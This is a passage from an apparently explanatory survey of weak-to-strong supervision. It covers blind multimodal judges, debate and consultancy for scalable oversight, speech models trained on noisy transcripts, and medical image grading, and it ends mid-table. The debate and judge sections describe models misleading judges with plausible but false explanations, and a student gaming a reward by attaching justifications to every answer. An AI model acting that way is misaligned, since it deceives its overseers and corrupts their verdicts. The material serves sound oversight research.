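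A judge that receives a picture may still act as if it cannot see it. Researchers test for this by altering the picture, keeping the text the same and checking whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish a judge that ignores the picture from one that cannot make out the altered detail. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates the two failures by also asking the judge the question directly. A judge that answers incorrectly probably misread the picture, while one that answers correctly but still ranks the wrong answer higher followed the text.

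### LLaVA: a teacher that never saw the pictures

In 2023, few people had access to a language model that could accept images, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used text-only GPT-4 to write training data for a multimodal model, LLaVA. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took photographs from COCO, for which people had already written captions and drawn boxes around objects.
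2. They gave GPT-4 the captions and a list of boxes, each with an object name and four coordinates. They also gave it a few handwritten examples of the output they wanted.
3. GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning, all worded as if it could see the photograph.
4. LLaVA learned to produce the same answers from the photograph itself, without the captions or boxes.

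LLaVA joined a frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, through a single linear layer. Before using GPT-4's data, the team trained this layer on 595,000 captioned pictures to turn CLIP's features into input that Vicuna could use.

None of the text-only teachers could see the images, but they differed in ability. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), GPT-4 understood the box coordinates well and ChatGPT did not. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote better data than ChatGPT, especially about where objects were.

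After training, LLaVA could answer questions about uncaptioned photographs, which its teacher, text-only GPT-4, could not do. On 90 questions about COCO photographs, its answers scored 85.1% as high as reference answers that GPT-4 had written from the captions and bounding boxes. Without training on GPT-4's data, it scored 21.5%. Text-only GPT-4 also graded the answers, so LLaVA may have gained some credit for writing like GPT-4. On a harder set of pictures, LLaVA scored 81.7% on reasoning questions but only about 52% on detailed descriptions, which suggests that it learned GPT-4's way of reasoning better than it learned to recognize what was in the pictures.

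LLaVA is not a clean case of weak-to-strong generalization, because GPT-4 was a much stronger language model than Vicuna and people supplied the facts about the pictures. LLaVA's ability to process images came from CLIP, and training on GPT-4's data taught the model to use that ability in conversation.

GPT-4 sometimes wrote question-answer pairs that were wrong about the picture, and *To See is to Believe* (2023) gives examples. If the captions mention a backpack but not its colour, for instance, GPT-4 has to guess when it writes about the colour. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that automatic filters cannot easily remove these errors.

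They also point out that the teacher has no information about what the student can perceive. If the list of boxes includes a suitcase too small for LLaVA's image encoder to make out, and GPT-4 correctly mentions it, LLaVA learns to name an object it cannot see. This kind of training encourages a model to guess. In one published example, LLaVA describes the rider of a motorcycle as a woman, although nobody is riding it.

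*To See is to Believe* replaced LLaVA's data with question-answer pairs from GPT-4V, which could process the images. Adding the data from text-only GPT-4 improved the overall results further, so data generated without access to the images was still useful.

*MR. Judge* (2025) uses a similar trick to train judges. A model uses a description of the image to explain its choice between two answers, and the researchers then replace phrases such as "based on the description" with "the image shows". The trained judge looks at the image itself, but it can still miss details, such as a person partly hidden behind another.

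### LLaVA-RLHF: giving the judge captions

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce LLaVA's hallucinations with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared 10,000 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair with fewer hallucinations. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained LLaVA to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model, a version of LLaVA, could see the picture but sometimes failed to notice invented details, so the student could earn a high score with a fluent, detailed but false answer. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five human captions for each COCO picture and, for another set of questions, written explanations of the correct answer. The student did not receive these texts and had to answer from the picture.

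The table shows results for a student with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench measures the general quality of answers, MMHal-Bench measures freedom from hallucination, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
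| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with added facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

With ordinary RLHF and the larger reward model, answers scored seven points higher on general quality but contained no fewer hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the student's tendency to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. Giving the reward model facts from captions improved the hallucination score, but the method also penalised long answers and wrong multiple-choice answers, so the captions may explain only part of the improvement. The hallucination benchmark, MMHal-Bench, has only 96 questions, and on the object benchmark POPE the score fell from 82.7 to 81.5.

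Captions also leave out most of what is in a picture, so a reward model that relies on them could accept a false detail about the background or reject a true one as made up.

### Comparing an answer with a written reference

A text-only judge can do very well if it is given the correct answer. For MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues had text-only GPT-4 judge answers about pictures, giving it the names of the objects in each picture and an answer written by a person. When they checked its verdicts on two models, it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

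*VisionThink* (2025) uses a text-only judge during training to score each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the correct one. The project found language models more accurate at this than vision-language models, and a check of 1,000 verdicts found no mistakes. The picture adds little once the correct answer is available, because the judge only has to decide whether two short texts agree. A student trained this way is not learning from weak supervision, because the judge's scores are based on correct labels.

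In CLAIR, GPT-4 rates an image caption by comparing it with reference captions. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) reports that these ratings match human ratings much better than older measures do. An extension called CLAIR-A brought similar gains for captions of audio recordings, although the language model cannot hear the recordings. If the reference is "a dog barks twice while a car passes", the model can reject "a dog barks at a passing train", but it cannot tell whether "a large dog barks" is right.

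LLaVA's recipe could be adapted to sound. A text model would receive a list such as "dog barking, 0 to 4 seconds; car horn, 3 seconds" and write questions and answers, and an audio model would learn to answer the questions from the recording. The text model could write a question about which sound began first, but it would have to guess the answer to one about which was louder, because the list doesn't include volume.

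### Debate before a judge who lacks the evidence

Without a reference, a blind judge has to rely on models that can see. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks. One was multimodal and used college-level questions with images, each reduced to two possible answers. The judge saw the image, as the debaters did, and was no weaker than they were, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model in the study that accepted images and played every role. The judge did significantly worse after consultancy than after debate or when it answered alone. The difference between debate and answering alone was not significant (p = 0.11).

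In that study, the reading tasks come closest to having a blind judge, because the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. Debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering without the article, but judges did best when they could read it themselves. The debaters could quote from the article, and a program checked that each quotation was genuine. Earlier work on one of these tasks suggests that the checked quotations helped more than the arguments did, and a debate about a picture has no equally simple check.

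*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models on the judge's verdicts, which Kenton and colleagues did not do. The debates were about a written story that the judge could not read. Models that were better at winning debates also produced transcripts slightly more useful to the judge. Training a single model to persuade the judge worked less well, partly because no opponent exposed its misleading arguments.

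Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used a text-only judge with 32 billion parameters that could not see the images. Four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions from three benchmarks. Whenever two of them disagreed, they debated for two rounds, each defending its original answer. The judge received the question, both answers, the transcript and each debater's description of the image. It rated every claim for relevance, plausibility and detail, kept the best ones and checked them against the debater's own description.

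The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions, in per cent.

| Debater | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Much of Molmo-O's 28.6-point gain probably came from facing opponents that were right more often than it was. Always choosing Qwen2.5-VL's answer would have given 55.0% on the questions it disputed, and debate scored 5.5 points higher. When one debater was much better than the other, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on the yes-or-no benchmark MME, involving the judge made the results worse.

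Adhikari and Lapata then trained models on the judge's reasoning, using different benchmarks for training and testing. LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% on average, and LLaVA-OneVision from 63.2% to 67.5%. Training on reasoning from consultancy lowered LLaVA-1.5's average to 43.4%.

These students learned from a judge that was weaker than them only in that it could not see the pictures. It was more than four times their size and had been trained to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary distillation of the judge's reasoning, especially since two of the benchmarks include mathematics or college-level problems. A strong ceiling, obtained by training the same students with ground-truth supervision, would show how much the judge's mistakes reduced the students' improvement.

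### How much can a judge get right without the picture?

A judge that cannot see the picture may still score well because the questions barely require it. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, text-only GPT-4 correctly answered 70.75% of the questions that came with an image. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 settle its disagreements with a version of LLaVA trained on ScienceQA, accuracy on these questions rose from LLaVA's 88.0% to 89.0%. They explain that some of these questions can be answered without the image, and GPT-4 could correct LLaVA on those.

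Adhikari and Lapata's main results do not include a judge that received only the question and the two answers. That baseline matters because the judge might have solved some problems by itself or ruled out an implausible answer. A useful experiment would give the same judge the question and answers alone, then add the descriptions, and then add the debate, since only the change at the last step would measure what the arguments contributed.

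Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran a similar check on judges that normally see the image. Six models chose the better of two answers, with and without the image. The figures are the percentages of their choices that matched people's on two benchmarks.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
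|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

The image never added more than about four points of accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the more informative answer, the one with more detail and explanation. In the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, people preferred that answer in about 68% of pairs, so always choosing it would have beaten all six judges without using the images. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was worse half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%, close to guessing.

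The image matters much more when a question depends on it. In *The Cost of Language* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer to 93.7% of 79 visual questions with the image and 48.1% without it. The researchers had selected these questions for another purpose and used different settings for the two runs, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the image helped.

### Can a judge detect a persuasive falsehood?

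Even judges that see the picture are easily misled by a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a picture, a question and one answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an explanation attached to the same answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
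|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

An ordinary justification did as much harm as an argument written with techniques of persuasion. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply more willing to accept answers, Cai and colleagues calculated

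$$d' = z(r_w) - z(r_c) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(r_w) + z(r_c)\right]$$

where $r_w$ and $r_c$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that a judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater willingness to accept. With the averages in the table, a plain justification changes $d'$ only from about 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they accepted more of everything.

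Explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers, but this is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points. A student trained on such verdicts could raise its reward by attaching a justification to every answer, right or wrong. Warning the judges or having them solve the question first gave limited protection that varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

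The judges were much better at detecting explanations that belonged to a different question, which a judge can do from the text alone. All 14 became more likely to reject an answer with such an explanation, even when the answer was correct.

A blind judge has less protection against a plausible falsehood because it cannot check the picture. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent debater can lead their judge to the wrong answer with an invented description. In consultancy, three of their four models convinced the judge more often than they were right. To measure the risk in debate, an experimenter could change one detail in an accurate description, have one debater defend the altered version, and count how often the judge sides with it. Some of the altered details should contradict the rest of the description, and others should be consistent with it.

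### What a blind supervisor can check

Suppose two models give different counts of the egrets in a photograph. One gives six and lists the position of each bird, and the other gives five. If two of the listed positions are almost identical, a judge who cannot see the photograph can conclude that the first model probably counted a bird twice. But if all six positions are well separated, the judge cannot tell whether one of them marks a white plastic bag.

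| Evidence | What a blind supervisor can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Description and argument | Whether they contradict each other | Whether a consistent description is true |
| Numbers read from a chart | Whether the sum or percentage follows from them | Whether the model read the bars correctly |
| Cited regions | Whether they lie inside the picture, overlap, or match the claimed count and layout | What is in each region |
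| Times cited in a recording | Whether their order supports the answer | Which sound occurs at each time |

Claim-by-claim checking, which worked well in RLAIF-V, needs a model that can process images. One compromise is to give a small vision model only the regions the debaters cite and have it identify what they contain. The blind judge would then rely on that model's accuracy, but only for narrow questions such as whether a region contains a bird.

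Errors that the debaters share are harder to catch. If both models overlook the same egret, they give the same wrong count and no debate takes place. Holding some debates even when the models agree would help little, unless something prompted one of them to re-examine the image. A small correctly labelled sample can reveal these shared errors, as it can when supervisors share mistakes.

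## Transcribing speech: students trained on noisy transcripts

In speech recognition, the weak supervisor has access to the recording but gets some of the words wrong. Its labels are transcripts, so a single label can contain dozens of separate errors. Researchers count them with the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "the egret landed by the pond" and the transcript reads "the regret landed by pond today", the transcript has one error of each kind, so its WER is 3/6, or 50%. WER can exceed 100% if a model inserts many extra words. Because a lower WER is better, the performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes the supervisor's WER minus the student's, divided by the supervisor's WER minus the ceiling's.

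WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually by removing a quirk such as a space inside contractions. A student can therefore appear to beat its labeller just by learning the test's format, unless the experimenter standardises both sets of transcripts the same way.

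### Where the weak labels come from

Some noisy transcripts come from people who wrote them carelessly or for another purpose. According to *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025), high-quality transcription can cost more than $150 per hour of speech. At that price, the study's 5,000 hours of classroom recordings would cost at least $750,000 to transcribe. The recordings already had transcripts, but these were very inaccurate because nobody had written them to train speech recognisers.

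The other source is pseudo-labels from an existing speech recogniser. They cost very little, but they contain that recogniser's systematic errors.

### Noisy student training

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted Noisy Student from images to speech. They used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, keeping the correct transcripts for 100 hours and treating the other 860 hours as unlabelled. After training a first model on the 100 hours, they repeated this cycle:

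1. The current model, combined with a language model, transcribed the 860 hours.
2. A filter discarded the transcripts with the lowest scores.
3. A new model trained on the remaining transcripts and the 100 correctly transcribed hours. During training, a program blanked out random stretches of time and bands of frequency in each recording. The labeller had received the recordings intact.
4. The new model became the labeller.

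Long transcripts have lower raw scores than short ones, so the filter used

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{S} - \mu\ell - \beta}{\sigma\sqrt{\ell}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the raw score and $\ell$ is the length in tokens (words or parts of words). The team fitted $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ on separate recordings so that a typical transcript of any length would score about zero. The third column below assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

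| Generation | Lowest score kept | Rough share kept | Maximum time mask | WER, clear speech | WER, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pseudo-labels | None | 40 | 5.5 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 40 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 80 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 80 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| 4 | −1 | 84% | 100 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | No limit | 100% | 100 | Plotted only | Plotted only |

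Generation 4 performed best, so the last round, which used every transcript, didn't help. Relaxing the filter gradually was better, as a version with only two rounds after the first model did worse with similar amounts of data. Masking also had to increase gradually. In tests with a smaller network, increasing the mask from 60 to 100 raised the WER on difficult speech from 14.5% to 17.8% at generation 2, but a mask of 100 worked best at generation 4, when there was more data.

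In a second experiment, Park and colleagues started with correct transcripts for all 960 hours of LibriSpeech and added 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks. WER fell from 1.9% to 1.7% on clear speech and from 4.1% to 3.4% on difficult speech. Filtering made no difference here, probably because the first model's transcripts were already good.

Both experiments are self-training, since every model also learned from correct transcripts. They are now mainly of historical interest. By 2021, the best word error rate on LibriSpeech's clear speech was 1.4%, compared with a reported human rate of 5.8%. But Radford and colleagues found that models trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person on other datasets. The basic method is still used, and Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, call self-training the standard remedy when a customer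 has recordings but no transcripts.

### What the language model adds

A language model can choose between words that sound alike. In the usual method, shallow fusion, the program looks for the transcript $y$ of a recording $x$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Suppose the recogniser gives "the regret landed by the pond" a probability of 55% and the version with "egret" 45%. The language model, trained only on text, rates the egret sentence 20 times as likely. With $\lambda = 0.3$, that factor counts as about 2.5, which is enough to give the egret sentence the higher combined score.

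A student trained on the corrected transcript can learn to link the sound to the right word, and it keeps that link when the language model is removed. Generation 4 scored 9.5% on difficult speech without the language model, not much worse than 8.6% with it.

Some of the student's improvement therefore comes from text that the first recogniser never trained on. A weak-to-strong experiment should score the recogniser and language model together as the supervisor, because both helped produce the labels. Otherwise the student's measured gain over its supervisor will include what the language model contributed.

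### Whisper and transcripts from the web

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the web. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes this as weak supervision because such transcripts may be inaccurate.

Many of the transcripts were the output of older speech recognisers. The team removed transcripts that showed signs of this, such as text entirely in capitals or lower case, or text without commas. After training a first model, they calculated its error rate on each source of data and manually inspected the large sources with high error rates. They found incomplete transcripts, transcripts misaligned with the audio, and machine-made captions that the automatic rules had missed.

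They removed machine-made transcripts because earlier research had found that training translation systems on a mix of human and machine output can considerably harm them. Speech recognition plausibly faces the same risk, because one widely used recogniser repeats the same mistakes across thousands of recordings, whereas thousands of people make different mistakes, many of which will cancel out.

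Whisper transcribed unfamiliar recordings well. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech's accurate transcripts, both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clear speech. On 13 other test sets, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0's averaged 29.3%. Variety in the training data apparently mattered more than accurate transcripts.

Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings. Four transcription services were better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and a fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, was better by 1.15 points. This comparison does not show whether Whisper surpassed its supervisors, because nobody tested the people who wrote its training transcripts.

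According to the model card for *Whisper large-v3*, OpenAI trained the model on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. The new model made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. Self-training on these pseudo-labels may not explain the whole improvement, because the new model also received more detailed audio input.

### Which errors wash out

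Random substitutions cancel out, as random errors at the edges of a mask do. If a labeller sometimes writes "regret" for "egret", with no pattern the student can detect, the student will still write "egret".

Errors that depend on a speaker's accent are different, because the student can recognise the accent. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on English speech with ten African accents. It fine-tuned a first model on correct transcripts for five accents and trained a student on pseudo-labels for the other five, then swapped the groups and repeated the test. With Whisper Small, the student's WER was equal to the first model's or up to 0.4 points worse on nine of the ten accents. On the tenth, Hausa, the student's WER was 58.2% and the first model's was 73.8%. If the first model produced the pseudo-labels, as the description of the method implies, the student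 performed almost exactly as well as its labeller on the other nine accents. Keeping only confident pseudo-labels did not help on average.

To correct the errors, Lin and colleagues trained two more models on the accents with known transcripts, one on correct transcripts and one on pseudo-labels. They subtracted the second model's weights from the first's and added the scaled difference to the student's weights. This lowered the average WER from 47.2% to 45.0% for Whisper Small and from 89.3% to 57.7% for the much weaker Whisper Tiny. Whisper Tiny's result is better than the 62.6% it reached when trained on correct transcripts, but that ceiling is unreliable because, on Twi-accented speech, training on correct transcripts made the model worse than before fine-tuning.

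Early versions of Whisper also output speaker names that were plausible but nearly always wrong, because many of the human transcripts in their web training data name the person speaking. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names.

Transcripts that standardize dialect probably have a similar effect. If transcribers always change "she been working" to "she has been working", the student will learn to make the same change. WER will not count this as an error if the test transcripts contain the same change. Flawed test labels cause the same bias in medical imaging.

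Dropped passages are harder to notice because the remaining text can still read well. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026) gives examples from a recogniser trained with pseudo-labels. In one, the speaker says "this cycle of suffering" and, 20 words later, "the end of every yoga class". The model skipped from the first "of" to the last and produced "this cycle of every yoga class". A confidence filter can miss such errors. In the fourth generation of noisy student training, a blank transcript of a long recording received a high score.

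Recognisers also invent text, particularly when a long recording contains a lot of silence. Misplaced transcripts could teach a model to do this, since they pair silence with words, but Radford and colleagues suspect the cause is that such models generate text one token at a time. *Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) offers some support for this. On long recordings, wav2vec 2.0, which does not generate text this way, repeated five-word sequences about a third as often as Whisper large-v2, although its WER was more than twice as high.

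### Students scored against their labellers

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closest to weak-to-strong generalization, though they do not use the term. Their student combined a pretrained audio encoder with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and had learned to transcribe speech by training on LibriSpeech. Several recognisers transcribed 54 hours of telephone calls to banks. The student's zero-shot WER on such calls was 66.4%, far worse than any recogniser's. The researchers then trained the student on each set of transcripts in two ways.

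The first was ordinary fine-tuning, and the second was GRPO, the method that Flow-GRPO adapts for image generators. The student generated four transcripts of each recording, and each transcript received a reward of 1 minus its WER against the pseudo-label. As with generated images, training depends on how each reward compares with the group's average.

Suppose the pseudo-label is "the regret landed by the pond", and all four of the student's transcripts correctly have "egret". Each loses a sixth of a point for disagreeing with the label, so the penalty doesn't change how any of them compares with the average. If one of them also has "a pond" instead of "the pond", it still ranks below the others, so the student learns from the correct part of the label and not from the mistake. But if one transcript has "regret", it gets a higher reward and the student learns the error.

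| Labeller | WER of its labels | Student, ordinary training | Student, GRPO | PGR, ordinary | PGR, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.42 | 32.11 | 14.06 | −35% | 79% |
| Whisper Small | 17.23 | 20.23 | 12.71 | −43% | 70% |
| Whisper Medium | 16.61 | 18.11 | 12.58 | −24% | 69% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.61 | 17.21 | 12.17 | −60% | 64% |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 11.05 | 13.83 | 11.35 | Gap too small | Gap too small |

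The PGRs are calculated from the published error rates, with ceilings of 10.27% for ordinary training and 10.78% for GRPO. They are approximate because Kumar and colleagues scored the labels on the training calls and the students on different calls. The difference in calls could explain a gap of about a point, but hardly the 12 points by which the GRPO student beat Whisper Tiny. Whisper Tiny, with 39 million parameters, is also far smaller than the student, so this is a good example of a strong student surpassing a weak supervisor. A direct comparison would need Whisper Tiny's score on the test calls, which is missing.

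The ordinarily trained student did worse than its labels every time, unlike the linear probes in the AlexNet experiment. Kumar and colleagues found that the student had copied nearly all of the individual errors in the transcripts. The GRPO student copied 68% of the errors in transcripts with only one error and 27% in those with more than ten. The 27% in the paper's abstract is therefore the figure for the worst transcripts, not an average.

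With Whisper Tiny's labels, ordinary training followed by GRPO gave a WER of 22.77%, much worse than GRPO alone. After the ordinary training, the student's four transcripts nearly always contained Whisper Tiny's errors, so their rewards hardly differed. With correct transcripts, the same sequence gave the lowest WER of all, 9.49%.

GRPO alone cannot work if the student never produces anything close to the right answer. The student could transcribe only English, so for Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian it first needed ordinary training, on less than six hours of speech per language. GRPO then lowered the character error rate in all four, for example from 58.8% to 49.9% in Vietnamese. But the student remained far behind Whisper, whose Vietnamese labels had a word error rate of only 6.1%. Training on correct transcripts did no better, with a character error rate of 51.0%, which suggests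 that the main obstacle was the small amount of speech or the student's lack of Vietnamese.

*uDistil-Whisper* (2024) cites a more favourable result for Arabic, in which a small Whisper student beat its larger teacher on average across several dialects.

*End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) used models based on Whisper small.en to produce grammatically corrected transcripts of speech. Pretraining on these transcripts helped small models but not the much larger Whisper large-v2. Pretraining large-v2 on its own, better transcripts also made no lasting difference once it had trained on human corrections.

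### Distil-Whisper: a larger model teaches a smaller one

Gandhi and colleagues at Hugging Face wanted a faster version of Whisper. Their student kept the audio encoder of Whisper large-v2 but only 2 of its 32 decoder layers, which made it half the size of large-v2. They trained it on large-v2's transcripts of about 21,000 hours of speech and on the probabilities large-v2 assigned to each token.

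This is ordinary distillation, and on short recordings the result was typical, with an average WER of 10.1% for the student and 9.1% for the teacher. On long recordings, the student was slightly ahead:

| Model | Insertions | Substitutions | Deletions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 (teacher) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Distil-Whisper (student) | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 11.6 |

The student confused more words than the teacher but invented fewer. One likely reason it invented fewer is that Gandhi and colleagues had compared the teacher's transcripts with existing reference transcripts and discarded those that differed too much, including many with invented text. In a shorter test, discarding transcripts with a WER above 10% removed 45% of the data and lowered the student's average WER from 13.4% to 11.4%. This filtering needs reference transcripts, which are missing in the situation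 that weak-to-strong experiments simulate.

The student's lead also depends on how the teacher transcribes long recordings. Both scores in the table come from cutting each recording into overlapping pieces and transcribing the pieces separately. When large-v2 transcribed each recording in order, as its designers intended, its WER was 10.4%, more than a percentage point lower than the student's.

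## Reading medical images: students trained on non-expert or single-reader labels

Medicine is the closest existing case to people supervising a model that may surpass them. The supervisor is a trained person, mistakes can harm patients, and for many scans nobody knows the right answer. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) report in *Who Said What* that two eye doctors gave the same retinal photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. When a doctor graded a photograph twice, the grades matched 70.7% of the time.

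A student trained on such labels could become more accurate than the doctors who wrote them, but scoring it against more of their labels would not show this. That requires a reference standard more trustworthy than the doctors' labels, such as a biopsy, a more accurate type of scan or the judgment of a specialist panel.

### Why the labeller's answers are a poor test

Suppose a reader correctly labels 80% of scans as healthy or diseased, a student is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

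$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The student is more accurate than the reader, but it scores 74% when measured against the reader's labels. Even a perfect student would score only 80%, because 20% of those labels are wrong.

A student trained on a reader's labels will probably share some of the reader's mistakes, which raises its score against those labels. The student and reader agree on a fraction $1 - e_s - e_r + 2c$ of scans, where $e_s$ and $e_r$ are their error rates and $c$ is the share of scans that both get wrong.

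| Student | True accuracy | Scans both get wrong | Score on the reader's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Better than the reader, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 2% | 74% |
| Better than the reader, all its mistakes shared | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| As accurate as the reader, most mistakes shared | 80% | 15% | 90% |
| Exact copy of the reader | 80% | 20% | 100% |

An experimenter who chose between these students by their scores on the reader's labels would choose the exact copy.

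Comparing the student with a second reader helps only partly. Two readers who are each 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes agree on 68% of scans, so a student that agrees with one of them on 74% seems more accurate than the other. But the student may agree more often only because it learned the first reader's mistakes.

### Beating one reader and beating a panel

If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The student with 90% accuracy is ten points better than the average reader but about as accurate as a panel of three. A panel of seven such readers would be right 96.7% of the time.

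Panels help less when readers share mistakes. If half of each reader's mistakes are on the same difficult scans, which every reader gets wrong, a majority vote of three is right only about 87% of the time, and no panel of such readers can exceed 90%.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show how to compare a model with its readers when no better standard exists. When two readers are both right, they must agree. If one reader being right makes the other no less likely to be right, they agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ readers, and counting each reader as agreeing perfectly with themselves, gives an upper limit on the average reader's accuracy:

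$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is reader $i$'s label. The student's agreement with the majority verdict gives a lower limit on its accuracy if, on scans the majority gets wrong, the student is more likely to be right than to choose any particular wrong answer. If this lower limit is above the readers' upper limit, the student is more accurate than the average reader.

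With three readers from the example, the student's lower limit is 81.7% and the readers' upper limit is 88.7%, so the test misses a real ten-point advantage. With seven readers, the student's lower limit rises to 87.3% and the readers' upper limit falls to 85.2%, so the test detects the advantage. But Xu and colleagues' formula for chance variation implies that reaching 95% confidence would take roughly 10,000 scans, each read by all seven people.

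The condition about the majority's mistakes is a problem for students trained on the same readers' labels. If the student has learned mistakes that the readers share, its agreement with the readers overstates its accuracy, and the test can wrongly classify it as superior. Xu and colleagues applied the method to text tasks, not to medicine.

### Retinal photographs: level with single doctors, behind panels

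In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-step scale. It learned from more than 1.6 million photographs labelled by a screening programme's graders and by ophthalmologists. For the test, three retina specialists graded photographs independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

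The table compares the model and human graders with that consensus on about 1,800 photographs. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Exactly the consensus grade |
|---|---|---|
| Three ophthalmologists, individually | 0.80 to 0.84 | Not given |
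| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 89.4% |
| Three retina specialists, individually | 0.80 to 0.91 | Not given |
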